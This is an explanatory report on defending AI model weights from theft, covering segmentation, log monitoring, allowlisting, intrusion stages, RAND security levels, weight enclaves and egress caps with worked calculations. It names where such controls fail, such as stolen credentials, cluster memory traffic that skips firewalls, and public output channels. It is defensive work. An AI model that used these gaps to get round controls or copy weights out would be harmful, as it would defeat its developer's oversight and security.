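# Network segmentation, centralised monitoring and binary allowlisting in the protection of AI model infrastructure

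## What is being protected, and how an intruder reaches it

Organisations use network segmentation, centralised monitoring and binary allowlisting to limit what an intruder can do after breaking into one of their computers. Segmentation divides a network into zones and controls the traffic between them. Centralised monitoring gathers activity records, or logs, from many machines in one place, where software and analysts search them for signs of an attack. Binary allowlisting lets a computer run only programs that the organisation has approved. All three are older than today's AI companies, and ordinary businesses use them too. Developers of large AI models use them, among many other measures, to protect model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

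### Why the weights are worth stealing

Making a set of weights takes a great deal of computing, data and research work. Running the finished model takes far less. A 2024 report on the theft of model weights by the US research organisation RAND cited estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for training Google's Gemini Ultra. Generating a thousand tokens, the words and parts of words that a language model processes, cost less than half a cent. At those rates, the money spent training GPT-4 would have paid for more than 15 trillion tokens of output. The figures are now out of date, but someone who steals the weights still avoids the cost of training.

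Besides the weights, a thief needs computers to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the structure its designers fix before training. Neither is much of an obstacle. RAND considers the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights, and an attacker who has the weights may be able to infer it.

A developer whose model weights are stolen loses control over how the model is used, as well as money. A developer that hosts its own model can watch how customers use it and block some requests. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic's report on how it guards its Claude models, malicious actors could use stolen weights to run a model on outside machines, beyond that monitoring. Thiergart (2025) said in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, that thieves can also remove the safety training a model received before release. The developer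 cannot recall a stolen copy. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, and cited press reports on models from Meta and Mistral.

Model weights are a file, so a developer can decide which machines hold them. Their size also helps the defender. The largest models take up terabytes, and RAND expected them to grow, which makes an unauthorised copy easier to notice or prevent. The techniques and design know-how behind AI progress are harder to contain. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) found them spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. A short conference talk can give such an insight away, and no network rule will stop it.

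### Where the weights sit and who touches them

A developer cannot simply lock that file in a vault, because its business consists of using it. RAND distinguished five environments in which weights need protection:

- training, where the weights come into being;
- research on trained large models, for example fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose);
- internal deployment, where the developer's own staff use the model;
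- public deployment, where customers send requests over the internet and receive answers;
- on-premises deployment, where a separate organisation runs the model on its own machines.

Public deployment is the hardest case for protecting the weights, because the servers that answer customers must hold the weights in memory and also send data to the outside world all day. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) puts that traffic at often hundreds of gigabytes a day. In its worked example, the servers' ordinary output each day is about 1 TB, the same size as the model.

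If a second, less protected copy of the weights exists, an intruder can steal that copy and avoid the defences around the first. Thiergart reported in May 2025 that researchers at some AI developers still kept weights on their own hardware and laptops, a practice she expected to decline.

The experts whom RAND interviewed disagreed about how many people should have access to a model's weights. Some held that the weights cannot be secure unless the developer cuts the number sharply, for instance to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. The disagreement matters less if, as RAND suggests, most uses of a model do not require free access to the whole file. A researcher who wants to see how a model answers a question, for example, can get the answer through a narrow software interface that does not expose the weights for copying.

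A fictional developer has 2,000 machines. Its staff work on 1,000 laptops. Researchers run experiments on 900 research servers, which they reach by signing in to two of them, the login nodes. Another 20 build servers turn source code into the finished programs that the company installs elsewhere. The remaining 80 servers form the weight enclave, the most isolated zone, which holds the model weights and only the systems that must read them. The company's best model takes up 1 TB, and no complete copy exists outside the enclave.

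So 96% of this company's machines do not hold the weights. Half of all its machines are laptops, which people use to open email and visit websites. An intruder will most probably start on a machine without the weights and have to move through the network to reach one that holds them.

### The stages of an intrusion

Security teams describe an intruder's steps using a shared vocabulary from ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques maintained by MITRE, a US non-profit organisation. ATT&CK groups the techniques under 15 tactics, which are the purposes they serve, such as stealing passwords or hiding.

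Anthropic used a shorter list when it prepared AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), the set of protections that it activated in May 2025 with the model Claude Opus 4. The company considered six attack vectors. Four of them are ways in:

- compromise of employee devices, such as laptops and phones;
- supply chain attacks, through the software libraries, development tools or cloud providers that the company relies on;
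- physical attacks, including office break-ins and coercion of employees;
- compromise of cloud-hosted infrastructure and services.

Midway through an intrusion, an attacker with limited access expands it, which is called privilege escalation. The intrusion ends with exfiltration, the removal of data.

Suppose someone attacks the fictional developer. ATT&CK's name for each step is given in parentheses. The attacker starts outside the network by gathering information (reconnaissance) and preparing accounts, servers and tools (resource development). Then an employee opens a compromised file (initial access), and a malicious program runs on one of the 1,000 laptops (execution). The intruder now tries to keep the foothold if the laptop restarts (persistence), communicate with it remotely (command and control) and look like normal activity (stealth).

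The laptop's owner has ordinary permissions, which rarely give access to the weights. According to CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, attackers can often enter and explore a network without privileges but need higher permissions to achieve their objectives. They may need an administrator's account on one machine, or an account that can reach a particular system. Stealing account names and passwords, which ATT&CK lists separately as credential access, often gives them this access too.

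The next stage is lateral movement, in which the intruder moves from the first compromised machine or account to others inside the same organisation. MITRE describes it as exploring the network to find the target and then pivoting through multiple systems and accounts to gain access to it. In the fictional company, the obvious path runs from the laptop to a login node and then across the research servers, in search of a machine or account connected to the enclave. The intruder alternates between gaining privileges and moving laterally, since each new machine may hold credentials that open the next. MITRE notes that intruders may bring their own remote access tools or use legitimate credentials and the tools already in the operating system. The second approach can be harder to notice.

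A less obvious path leads through the build servers. There are only 20, but the programs they produce end up on other machines, possibly including those in the enclave. How much a machine matters to the defender therefore depends on what it can affect as well as what it stores.

Once on an enclave server, the intruder needs permission to read the weights (collection, in ATT&CK's terms) and then has to move 1 TB across the company's boundary without anyone stopping the transfer (exfiltration). Of the two remaining tactics, impact (manipulating or destroying systems and data) is not necessary for a theft. Defence impairment (trying to break the security tools so that defenders cannot see or trust what is happening) can occur at almost any point.

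Some attackers do not need to break in. A dishonest researcher, for example, already has a laptop, an account and the right to sign in on a login node. RAND's full catalogue lists 38 attack vectors, including bribery, extortion and armed break-in, and RAND warns that heavy investment against one category does not make up for gaps in another. Segmentation, monitoring and allowlisting mainly address the digital attacks in that catalogue.

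### Attackers and security levels

How strong the controls must be depends on who is attacking. RAND defined five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, by the people, time, money and prior advantages behind a single operation. Each class includes the abilities of the classes below it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept these definitions in 2026.

| Class | People and time | Budget, up to | Prior advantages | Examples |
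|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional expertise, several days | $1,000 | None | Hobbyists; untargeted mass attacks |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority targets |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; for insiders, access but far fewer resources | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
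| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, a year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state powers, such as interception of communications | Many intelligence agencies and leading state-sponsored groups |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states |

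Five security levels match the five classes. A system at SL1 can likely thwart amateur attempts (OC1), one at SL2 most professional opportunistic efforts (OC2), one at SL3 cybercrime syndicates and insiders (OC3), and one at SL4 most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions (OC4). SL5 is defined more tentatively, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most OC5 operations. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable and that developers would probably need help from the national security community to reach it.

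These levels summarise the judgement of experts, who converged on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the upper levels. Their views ranged from the claim that SL3 measures suffice against every attacker to the claim that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND also scored each attack vector by the chance that a single operation using it succeeds, but repeated attempts raise the chance of at least one success. If each attempt has a 5% chance, ten independent attempts have a 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 40%, chance of succeeding at least once. States capable of OC4 operations can mount more than 100 of them a year, though not all against one company.

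Thiergart, who co-leads an industry task force on SL5, estimated in May 2025 that most leading developers were between finishing SL2 and solidly reaching SL3, and that some were well below that. She presented this as her own informal assessment, and it is now more than a year old.

Anthropic's ASL-3 target resembles SL3 but leaves out some of the attackers in OC3. The ASL-3 target covers criminal groups, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams, untargeted state-sponsored attacks and "basic" insiders, meaning people without access to systems that process the weights. It excludes insiders who have such access or can request it, whereas RAND's OC3 includes insiders with significant access to sensitive resources, such as a senior member of the research team.

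### Defence in depth and the three controls

RAND defines defence in depth as multiple layers of security controls that provide redundancy in case some of them fail. From SL3 upwards, in RAND's view, a defender must assume that the attacker has some unexpected access or ability, perhaps because the attacker is an insider or knows of a software flaw that the vendor does not. Any one layer may therefore prove useless, so RAND calls for independent layers, each of which should hold even if all the others have failed.

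Segmentation hinders lateral movement. On a network without internal boundaries, malware on any of the fictional developer's laptops could try to connect directly to all 80 enclave servers. If the network is divided into zones with rules about the traffic between them, the same laptop can reach only a login node and a few office services, and the intruder has to find a permitted path onwards. Zone boundaries are also a good place to set an egress limit, a cap on how much data can leave in a given time, which is useful when the file to be protected is 1 TB.

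Binary allowlisting lets a computer run only approved programs, so the operating system does not start the malicious program on the employee's laptop. Anthropic introduced allowlisting on its devices alongside endpoint detection and response (EDR), software that records what happens on a machine and can stop or isolate it. The company says that the combination blocks less sophisticated malware, and that industry experience has shown such controls to be particularly effective against unauthorised or malicious software. MITRE's account of lateral movement describes intruders who sign in with stolen passwords and use tools already installed. Allowlisting does not catch them because they bring no new program for it to block.

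Centralised monitoring can help at every stage, but on its own it only detects, and someone still has to act before the weights are stolen. Machines send copies of their logs to a security information and event management system (SIEM), which searches them and raises alerts. If one account signs in to 40 research servers within an hour, each server records one unremarkable sign-in, and the pattern is visible only when the records are combined. The copies also guard against defence impairment. An intruder who takes over a server may be able to alter its log, but cannot alter the entries already sent to the SIEM without breaking into that system too.

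## Network segmentation: deciding which machines can talk to which

For a long time organisations concentrated their network defences at one boundary, between their own machines and the internet. Anyone who signed in from the inside could reach many systems. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), a guide from the US standards agency NIST, names unauthorised lateral movement as one of the biggest challenges this practice left for federal agencies. Segmentation adds boundaries inside the network to limit that movement.

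### From an inventory to a set of rules

Segmentation begins with a list of machines, sorted by how much damage an intruder could do from each. At the fictional developer, the 80 enclave servers come first, followed by the 20 build servers, whose programs may run in the enclave. The laptops hold the least sensitive material but are where an intruder is most likely to start.

Next, the designers list the flows that each group needs. A flow has a source, a destination and a service. For example, laptops may open remote sign-in sessions on the login nodes. A default-deny rule blocks any flow that is not on the list.

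CISA's *Microsegmentation in Zero Trust Part One* (2025) divides segmentation into four phases: choose what to segment, find everything it depends on, choose a policy, then test and deploy it. If nobody lists the nightly backup in the second phase, the backup stops when default deny takes effect. CISA therefore suggests running new rules first in a permissive mode, which lets all traffic through but flags whatever the rules would have blocked. Staff can then decide whether the flagged traffic needs a new rule or should not exist. One agency that CISA worked with refined its rules this way and had a pilot group of users test each system before the switch.

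CISA lets each organisation decide what to segment first, but gives the example of starting with whatever is easiest and moving on to critical assets after some practice. That order suits an ordinary office better than an AI developer, whose most valuable file would stay exposed in the meantime.

*An Explainable Federated Framework for Zero Trust Micro-Segmentation in IIoT Networks* (2026) distinguishes rules that identify machines by network address, by groups with the same access needs, and by labels attached to each machine. On a research cluster, a job runs on whichever servers are free, so an address-based rule for that job would need rewriting every time it moved, whereas a label can move with it.

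### Where the blocking happens

A written rule has no effect until some piece of equipment or software enforces it. The main options, most of them from CISA's overview, have different blind spots:

- **Network devices.** Firewalls and routers block traffic that passes through them. An organisation can often reuse equipment it already has, but these devices have limited sight of which user or application is behind a connection.
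- **The machine itself.** Software on each laptop or server filters its connections, and on a laptop it keeps working when the owner is at home. Every machine needs the software, which may not run on older or specialised equipment. *Micro-Segmentation Anomaly Detection in Zero-Trust Software-Defined Network Fabrics* (2026) notes that early versions isolated workloads well but used a lot of the machine's resources.
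- **The hypervisor.** This is the program that runs several virtual machines on one physical server. It sits outside the virtual machines, so an intruder who controls one of them cannot simply switch the filter off.
- **Container and cloud platforms.** Their built-in controls fit closely with the applications they run, but tie the organisation to one platform.
- **Service identities.** Each program proves with a cryptographic credential which service it is, and the receiving side accepts only the services on its list.

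CISA expects most organisations to combine several of these. It also advises them to work out how an adversary could bypass each one, and to monitor any bypass they cannot block.

### Zones, microsegments and zero trust

The coarsest design puts a firewall between large zones, such as development and production. CISA calls this macrosegmentation. It needs few rules and is comparatively easy to manage, but machines inside a zone can usually reach one another freely. Rose and colleagues call such an area an implicit trust zone and compare it to an airport boarding area, where everyone past the security checkpoint is treated as equally trusted and the checkpoint no longer controls where they go. They recommend making the area as small as possible and moving the checkpoint closer to whatever it protects.

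Microsegmentation draws the boundary around a single machine, job or service. A traditional network might put every server in a data centre in one segment, while microsegmentation lets each server communicate only with those it needs for its function. This requires more rules. According to CISA, fine segments limit lateral movement but are a challenge to develop and maintain, while coarse ones are easier to run but may need additional protection and monitoring.

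In a zero trust design, the system checks the identity, device and permissions behind each request before granting access, wherever on the network the request comes from. When a researcher asks to open a dataset, for example, the request goes to a policy enforcement point, which may be a gateway in front of the storage server. The gateway passes it to a policy decision point, which checks who the researcher is, whether the laptop has its security updates, what the dataset requires and perhaps whether the request fits the researcher's usual behaviour. The system logs the decision, and the gateway opens or refuses the connection. Permission for one resource does not carry over to the next, and the system can cut off a session when circumstances change.

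Segmentation is still useful in a zero trust architecture. Rose and colleagues describe three ways to build one: microsegmentation, policies based mainly on the requester's identity, and a central controller that reconfigures the network as it approves requests. They say a full solution has elements of all three. The identity-based approach often lets any device connect to the underlying network and checks permission only at the resources, so an intruder can still explore the network or flood it with traffic. For a weight enclave, a developer would want both the network and the server to block unauthorised access.

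Organisations can build all this from commercially available products. NIST and 24 collaborators used such products to assemble 19 example implementations. The exercise showed that the parts fit together but did not measure how often they stop an intruder.

### Counting the routes

If the fictional developer's network were flat, with no internal boundaries, each of its 2,000 machines could open a connection to each of the other 1,999. That makes 2,000 × 1,999 = 3,998,000 possible connections, counting each direction separately. An intruder on any laptop could connect directly to every enclave server.

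The company now adopts default deny, permitting only a short list of flows. In a second version, it also divides its 900 research servers, including the two login nodes, into 90 groups of ten, one for each research job. The login nodes can still reach every research server so that researchers can get to their jobs.

| Permitted connections | Zones only | Zones and jobs of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Each laptop to the two login nodes | 1,000 × 2 = 2,000 | 2,000 |
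| Research servers to one another | 900 × 899 = 809,100 | 90 × 10 × 9 = 8,100 |
| Login nodes to research servers outside their own group | Included above | 2 × 890 = 1,780 |
| Research servers to one build server | 900 | 900 |
| Build servers to one another | 20 × 19 = 380 | 380 |
| One build server to one enclave server | 1 | 1 |
| Enclave servers to one another | 80 × 79 = 6,320 | 6,320 |
| **Total** | **818,701** | **19,481** |

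The zones remove about 80% of the original pairs. Nearly all the remaining pairs join one research server to another, so dividing the servers by job brings the total below 0.5% of the flat network's.

One build server accepts connections from research servers, and a second connects to the enclave. An intruder on a laptop therefore has to go through a login node, the first build server, the second build server and the one enclave server that accepts outside connections before reaching any of the other 79. The shortest path to most of the enclave has grown from one step to five.

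Dividing the research servers into jobs removes some 799,000 pairs but does not lengthen that path, because the login nodes connect directly to the first build server. The division does protect each research job from an intruder in another.

In both versions, an intruder who starts on a laptop can still reach all 1,000 servers in stages, including those in the enclave. But segmentation removes most of the routes, so every path from a laptop to the weights runs through one of the two login nodes, two particular build servers and one particular enclave server. These five machines deserve the strictest configuration and the closest monitoring.

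The totals can also hide a serious mistake. Suppose an administrator lets one login node connect directly to an enclave server. The number of permitted pairs rises only from 19,481 to 19,482, but the path from a laptop to most of the enclave shortens from five steps to three and no longer passes through the build servers. To catch this, a company has to recalculate the paths to its most valuable machines whenever a rule changes, rather than only count the connections it permits.

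### Why AI clusters are hard to divide

Developers train large models on clusters of servers with graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the calculation. These clusters have several features that ordinary office networks lack or use less.

A training job may occupy hundreds or thousands of servers that continually exchange results, so a segment cannot be smaller than the job inside it. If one job took 450 of the fictional company's research servers and all of them could contact one another, there would be 450 × 449 = 202,050 permitted pairs, more than ten times the total for the whole company when each job used ten servers.

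On many clusters, the network card of one server can write directly into the memory of another, a technique called remote direct memory access. This saves time because the data skip the operating system, but they also skip its firewall, so rules on the host do not apply to this traffic. The defender has to enforce rules for it in the switches or network cards, and update them each time a job starts or ends. Where that is impractical, a gateway at the edge of the cluster can check what enters. Rose and colleagues describe this arrangement for resources that cannot each have a gateway, and note that it protects the collection but may not be able to protect each member.

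A count of the pairs of machines that can connect to each other omits routes through shared storage. Two jobs that cannot open a connection to each other may still read and write the same file system, so an intruder in one job could alter a file that the other later loads. Giving each job its own storage area, with read-only access to common datasets, removes much of this risk but makes it harder for researchers to share results.

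The tools that run the cluster create other routes between machines. The scheduler, which assigns jobs to servers, must be able to start programs on all of them, so whoever controls it can cross every boundary between jobs. Most servers also contain a management controller, a small separate computer that lets staff restart or reinstall the machine remotely, even when it is switched off. The controller has its own network connection, which the server's firewall does not cover. Defenders usually put these controllers in a separate network zone that only a few administrators' machines can reach. CISA singles out management networks as needing strict controls and monitoring.

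In a rented cluster, customers create machines, copy disks and edit network rules through the cloud provider's control plane. An account with enough permission there can bypass the segmentation by rewriting its rules. Rose and colleagues describe the same danger for the components that make zero trust decisions, and call for logging and auditing every change to those components' configuration.

### What researchers have measured

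Few studies quantify the effect of segmentation, and those that do rely mostly on models. *Towards a Zero-Trust Micro-segmentation Network Security Strategy* (Basta, Ikram and colleagues, 2021) used the firewall rules of two real organisations to compare each network with a flat version of itself. The researchers calculated what an attacker could reach, without attacking the networks. One author works for ditno, a company that sells microsegmentation.

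| Measure | University, flat | University, segmented | Care organisation, flat | Care organisation, segmented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines | 300 | 300 | 238 | 238 |
| Permitted pairs | 90,000 | 4,045 | 56,644 | 3,007 |
| Average shortest path, in steps | 1 | 2.14 | 1 | 2.17 |
| Fall in pairs connected directly or by stages | – | 5.6% | – | 27.3% |

The pattern matches the worked example. Segmentation removed about 95% of the direct connections and roughly doubled the length of the average path. Yet at the university, an intruder moving in stages could get from one machine to another in more than 94% of cases. Basta and colleagues attribute this to management services that connect to a large part of the network, such as the user directory, backup and clock synchronisation. The university had more of these services than the care organisation.

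The researchers also had a scan of software flaws, but only for the university's machines. They used it to build an attack graph, which maps the chains of steps an attacker could take to exploit those flaws and take over a machine. After segmentation, the number of shortest chains fell from about 1.6 million to 3,455, and their average length rose from five steps to ten. The very shortest chains still took two steps, and 265 of the original 359 remained. A combined risk score, which accounts for the severity of each flaw, improved by only 20% on average, because segmentation doesn't remove the flaws.

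Basta and colleagues summarise their results as an improvement of 60% to 90%, but many of the individual results lie outside that range. The number of shortest chains fell by more than 99%, but the number of two-step chains fell by only 26%. The number of pairs connected directly or by stages fell by 5.6% and 27.3%, and these figures bear most directly on whether a determined intruder can reach a target. The flat versions are also a worst case, in which every machine may contact every other through any of 65,535 ports, the numbered channels that services use. A company that already has a few internal firewalls would gain less.

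In *Quantifying the mission impact of network-level cyber defensive mitigations* (2017), Wagner, Şahin and colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US defence research centre, simulated intrusions into a network of 250 machines supporting a military air operations centre. Teams of three users had to pass a piece of work through three databases, which took three days if nothing went wrong. An attacker on the internet tried to get in and spread, and any compromised machine was out of action until the defenders cleaned it. The researchers ran the simulation 1,500 times and compared six network designs.

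In the simulation, dividing the network into four segments raised the relevant machines' availability from 85.2% to 96.8% and cut the average delay to the work from about nine days to about nine hours. The true gap may be wider, because many runs on the undivided network reached the 30-day limit before the work was finished.

Finer segmentation did not bring a clear further gain. Wagner and colleagues tried four designs that separated the teams from one another or grouped them into small segments. The best reached 97.2% availability, hardly more than the simple four-part design. Two of the others had slightly lower availability than the undivided network, although all four reduced the delay. So where designers draw the boundaries, and which services they allow across them, can matter more than the number of boundaries.

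In this model, infection spreads as *I*(*t*) = *I*(0) × e<sup>*βNt*</sup>, where *I*(*t*) is the number of infected machines after *t* days, *N* is the number of machines in the segment and *β* is the rate of spread. With *β* at 0.0003, a value from the study's mildest scenario, one infected machine becomes about 90 after 60 days in a segment of 250, but about three in a segment of 62. Because the segment's size is in the exponent, the large slowing effect of small segments is built into the model. The model also covers only malware that spreads from machine to machine and disables them. Someone who wants to copy a single file would choose a path to it and leave most machines alone, so these results apply only partly to weight theft.

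The same laboratory looked at the price of segmentation. Wagner, Şahin and colleagues, in *Automatic Generation of Cyber Architectures Optimized for Security, Cost, and Mission Performance*, wrote a program that searches for good designs by splitting and merging segments, changing the services between them and adjusting how often the defenders patch software and clean machines. It scores each design on a weighted sum of security risk, maintenance cost and lost work. For *N* segments, out of a maximum *M* that the staff can support, the cost is

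C = (e<sup>*kN*/*M*</sup> − 1) / (e<sup>*k*</sup> − 1),

where *k* sets how steeply it rises. In the experiments *M* was 25 and *k* was 6. Ten segments then cost about 2.5% of the maximum and twenty cost about 30%. The researchers assumed this curve and did not measure it at any organisation. Across 66 searches, different weightings of the three goals could produce very different designs. The paper also names an obstacle that no search program removes: many organisations do not know which machines their work depends on, so they cannot predict what a new boundary will break.

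In the model, extra steps help even when a route remains, because a service is open to attack only part of the time. Using vulnerability data mostly from 2000 to 2007, the researchers estimated that a typical service acquires a new flaw every 65 days, that attackers have a working exploit about five days later, and that a patch takes about 25 days to appear. An intruder who has to cross several boundaries needs a usable flaw or a stolen credential at each one, and the defenders can patch and clean up in the meantime. These intervals are too old to use as estimates for today.

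Tests with human attackers are rarer. For *Efficacy of micro segmentation*, the security testing company Bishop Fox simulated attacks on networks protected by an Illumio product. Under stricter controls, the testers took longer to reach sensitive data and triggered more events that a defender could have detected. The direction of this result is plausible and agrees with the models, but Illumio sells the product and built the test networks, so the size of the effect is little guide to networks it did not design. Independent measurements remain scarce, and *Micro-Segmentation Anomaly Detection in Zero-Trust Software-Defined Network Fabrics* still cites the 2021 work by Basta and colleagues for its quantitative comparison of segmented and flat networks. None of these studies examined a GPU cluster.

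### When the intruder has a valid account

The main objection to segmentation is that an attacker with stolen credentials can use permitted connections. If an intruder takes over a researcher's laptop and account at the fictional company, the firewall still lets the laptop connect to a login node, because that connection is on the list of permitted flows. Rose and colleagues accept this point. In their example, an attacker who has both the credentials and the company laptop of a human resources employee may still be able to open the employee database.

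They reply that identity-based rules limit what an intruder with a researcher's account can do. NIST's *ZTA Model for Access Control in Cloud-Native Application* (2023), a draft guide, describes a shift from rules based on network addresses to rules that also require the identity of applications and services. If an address-based rule lets the login node connect to the first build server, any program on that node can connect, whoever runs it. An identity-based rule can admit only the service that submits source code, acting for a named researcher, and limit it to that task. The intruder could still submit code, which is dangerous, but could not sign in to the build server and look for a way to reach other machines.

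Checks on the device and a second sign-in factor, such as a hardware key, add further protection, because a stolen password alone is no longer enough. The system can also refuse a request that departs from the account's usual behaviour. A thief who does take over an account can still do whatever its owner may do, including reading the weights if the owner has that access. Rose and colleagues write that zero trust prevents compromised accounts from moving laterally through the network, but their example supports only the weaker claim that such an account cannot exceed its owner's permissions.

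Rose and colleagues predict that attackers will adapt by targeting the most important accounts. This is a practical reason to limit how many people can access the weights, a measure RAND's experts disagreed about. The policy decision point also becomes a target, because an intruder who controls it can approve any request.

Automated accounts are a particular weakness. Rose and colleagues warn that software agents may face weaker authentication checks than people, for example by presenting a fixed key where an employee would also need a second factor. An AI developer has many such accounts, because programs start jobs, move data and install updates with nobody present to confirm a sign-in. Short-lived credentials that work only from one machine and for one task reduce what a thief can do with them, though an intruder who controls that machine can still use them until they expire.

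## Isolating the weights and capping what can leave

The rules described so far do not limit how much data an intruder with a valid account can take out through a permitted connection. A developer can further protect the zone that holds the weights by giving it as few connections as possible and limiting how much data can leave through them.

### An enclave inside an air gap

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes such a zone in detail. It is a preliminary draft, version 0.1, which the SL5 task force published in March 2026. It concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and hardware.

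The outer boundary in this design is an air gap, so the developer's SL5 network has no connection to the internet or any other outside network. It can still span several sites, including remote offices. Traffic between sites passes through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the data.

Within this network, training, fine-tuning, running the model and studying its internal workings take place in weight enclaves. Less risky models and most experiments stay outside. Only software that the developer has tested and signed may run in an enclave.

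Each enclave occupies a single facility, and no network link joins two enclaves directly. Staff elsewhere on the SL5 network can send code in and receive answers through controlled interfaces, but hardware caps the outbound bandwidth. Anything too large for the cap has to travel on encrypted storage media under physical safeguards.

Thiergart and colleagues want the cap to prevent theft even if nobody notices the attempt. They say this assumes that the weights are much larger than the outputs that need to leave. A developer can reduce those outputs by moving systems that need a lot of data into the enclave, removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers, or sending out summaries instead of raw results.

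The single-facility rule could make it hard to train one model across several sites. The sites have to exchange updates, and a full set of updates can be about as large as the weights. Under a cap of 50 GB a year, sending 1 TB once would take 20 years. Thiergart and colleagues suggest, as a speculative example, that some training might work with one exchange a day on physical media. They leave open whether encrypted long-distance links could ever be secure enough against the most capable states. If they can't be, they write, the rule could severely constrain training across sites or prevent it entirely.

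An air gap makes intrusion harder but not impossible. RAND cites a review by the security company ESET of 15 years of state efforts to cross air gaps. The draft's SL5 network has no publicly accessible systems because the draft is mainly for a developer close to automating its own AI research, whose models would be worth more used internally than sold to customers. In its own version of SL5, RAND exempts production use from complete isolation and calls for more research on protecting models that serve the public.

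An isolated network still leaves the weights exposed to anyone who controls an enclave server, because the server must decrypt them to use them. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. The processor decrypts the weights only inside a hardware-protected area that the rest of the machine cannot read, and runs only approved code there. RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that it was the next strategic step, though it was not ready for production in mid-2024. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders and experts ranked areas of work by importance, placing confidential computing fourth and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth. Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps in commercial AI chips, whose makers exclude physical attacks from the threats they design against.

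### Three ways to work with the weights

Researchers need to use the weights, and some need to examine them closely. From SL3 upwards, RAND proposes that nobody, including authorised staff, have direct read access to a copy. Everyone would instead work through an interface that makes copying difficult, and RAND suggests three kinds.

The narrowest interface is a set of functions that the security team has reviewed and certified. For public use, the interface accepts text and returns only the model's output. Trusted researchers who fine-tune the model get two more functions. One passes data forward through the model and returns the result from its final layer, and the other passes correction signals backwards. Certification has to consider repeated use as well as single requests, because someone could extract the whole file by repeatedly calling a function that returns one weight at a time.

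A more flexible interface lets authorised users run any code next to the weights, but caps how much output they can take away. RAND suggests keeping total output per year below 1% of the size of the weights. In one example, the server has an input channel for code and data and a separate output channel limited to 400 KB an hour.

RAND proposes an isolated room for work that needs unlimited output. Engineers there can handle the weights freely on computers with no network connection and no working USB or Bluetooth, and guards stop people from bringing electronic devices in or out. This relies on people being unable to carry much out in their heads or on paper. It is also the most expensive option and the hardest to extend to many staff.

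RAND would limit capped access to 100 people, access to the isolated room to 50 and the ability to copy the weights to 20. Several people, including a senior executive, would have to approve each full copy, for instance to set up a new data centre. These rules would disrupt existing work. RAND notes that popular software for debugging and interpretability research needs full access to the weights and so fits none of the three interfaces.

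### How long a copy would take

The protection that an egress limit gives can be written as a simple formula:

*T* = *S* / *r*,

where *T* is the time needed to copy the weights, *S* is their effective size and *r* is the rate at which data may leave. The effective size is the smallest amount of data that would give a thief a useful model.

That amount may be far below the size of the file. Models often still work well when each weight is shortened to 4 bits. Many models are also divided into parts called experts, only some of which process any given token, and RAND warns that a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. If the fictional developer's 1 TB model uses 16 bits per weight, a 4-bit version would take up 250 GB, and a quarter of that is 62.5 GB. RAND advises developers to assume an effective size of at most a tenth of the real size, and preferably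 less. The calculations below use 100 GB.

| Permitted output | Amount per year | Time to copy 100 GB |
|---|---|---|
| One server, 400 KB an hour | 3.5 GB | Over 28 years |
| All connections together, 5% of 1 TB a year | 50 GB | 2 years |
| One researcher, 1 GB a month | 12 GB | Just over 8 years |
| 50 researchers, 1 GB a month each | 600 GB | 2 months |
| Public service, 1 billion tokens a day | 776 GB | 47 days |

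RAND describes 400 KB an hour as about 100 bits per second. The rate is about 111 bytes, or 889 bits, per second, so RAND probably meant "bytes".

The monthly quota of 1 GB is also RAND's example, as is a maximum of 50 accounts. One stolen account poses little danger at that rate, but an intruder who controls all 50 can copy the effective weights in two months. Per-account quotas therefore need a cap on the total as well. At SL4, RAND calls for a limit on the combined output of all connections, for example 5% of the size of the weights per year. Copying enough to be useful would take two years if the 5% is based on the real size of the weights, and 20 years if it is based on the effective size.

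RAND wants hardware, such as low-bandwidth cables, to enforce the SL4 limit. An intruder with administrator rights could raise a limit set in software, but would have to enter the building to replace a cable. Fifty gigabytes a year is about 12.7 kilobits per second, slower than the dial-up modems of the late 1990s. Without a cap, an ordinary data-centre link of 10 gigabits per second could carry 100 GB in 80 seconds.

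Rinberg and colleagues divide leaks by how much time they give the defender. A fast leak is over before anyone can intervene, for example when thousands of servers each send out a small piece. A leak that lasts days or weeks gives an incident team a chance to stop it. If the leak takes months or years, the model may have lost its value before the copy is complete. Two years is a long time for a model that its developer will soon replace, but perhaps not for one whose abilities would still be dangerous after that.

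### The problem of public answers

In the last row of the table, the fictional developer begins to serve customers from its enclave. Seventeen bits can identify any token in a vocabulary of 131,072, so a billion tokens a day come to about 2.1 GB. The company cannot set its daily cap below that without refusing customers. An intruder who could use the whole channel could take out 100 GB in 47 days without exceeding the cap.

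Rate limits on individual accounts help only a little. RAND estimates that even a limit of 100 tokens per second for each set of credentials would probably stretch the theft of a full set of weights over months. But 116 accounts running continuously at that rate together produce a billion tokens a day.

In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued for capping all uploads in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*. He argued that a cap could prevent theft even by someone who has taken over all the servers that run a model, if everything the model sends out over its lifetime is not much larger than the model itself.

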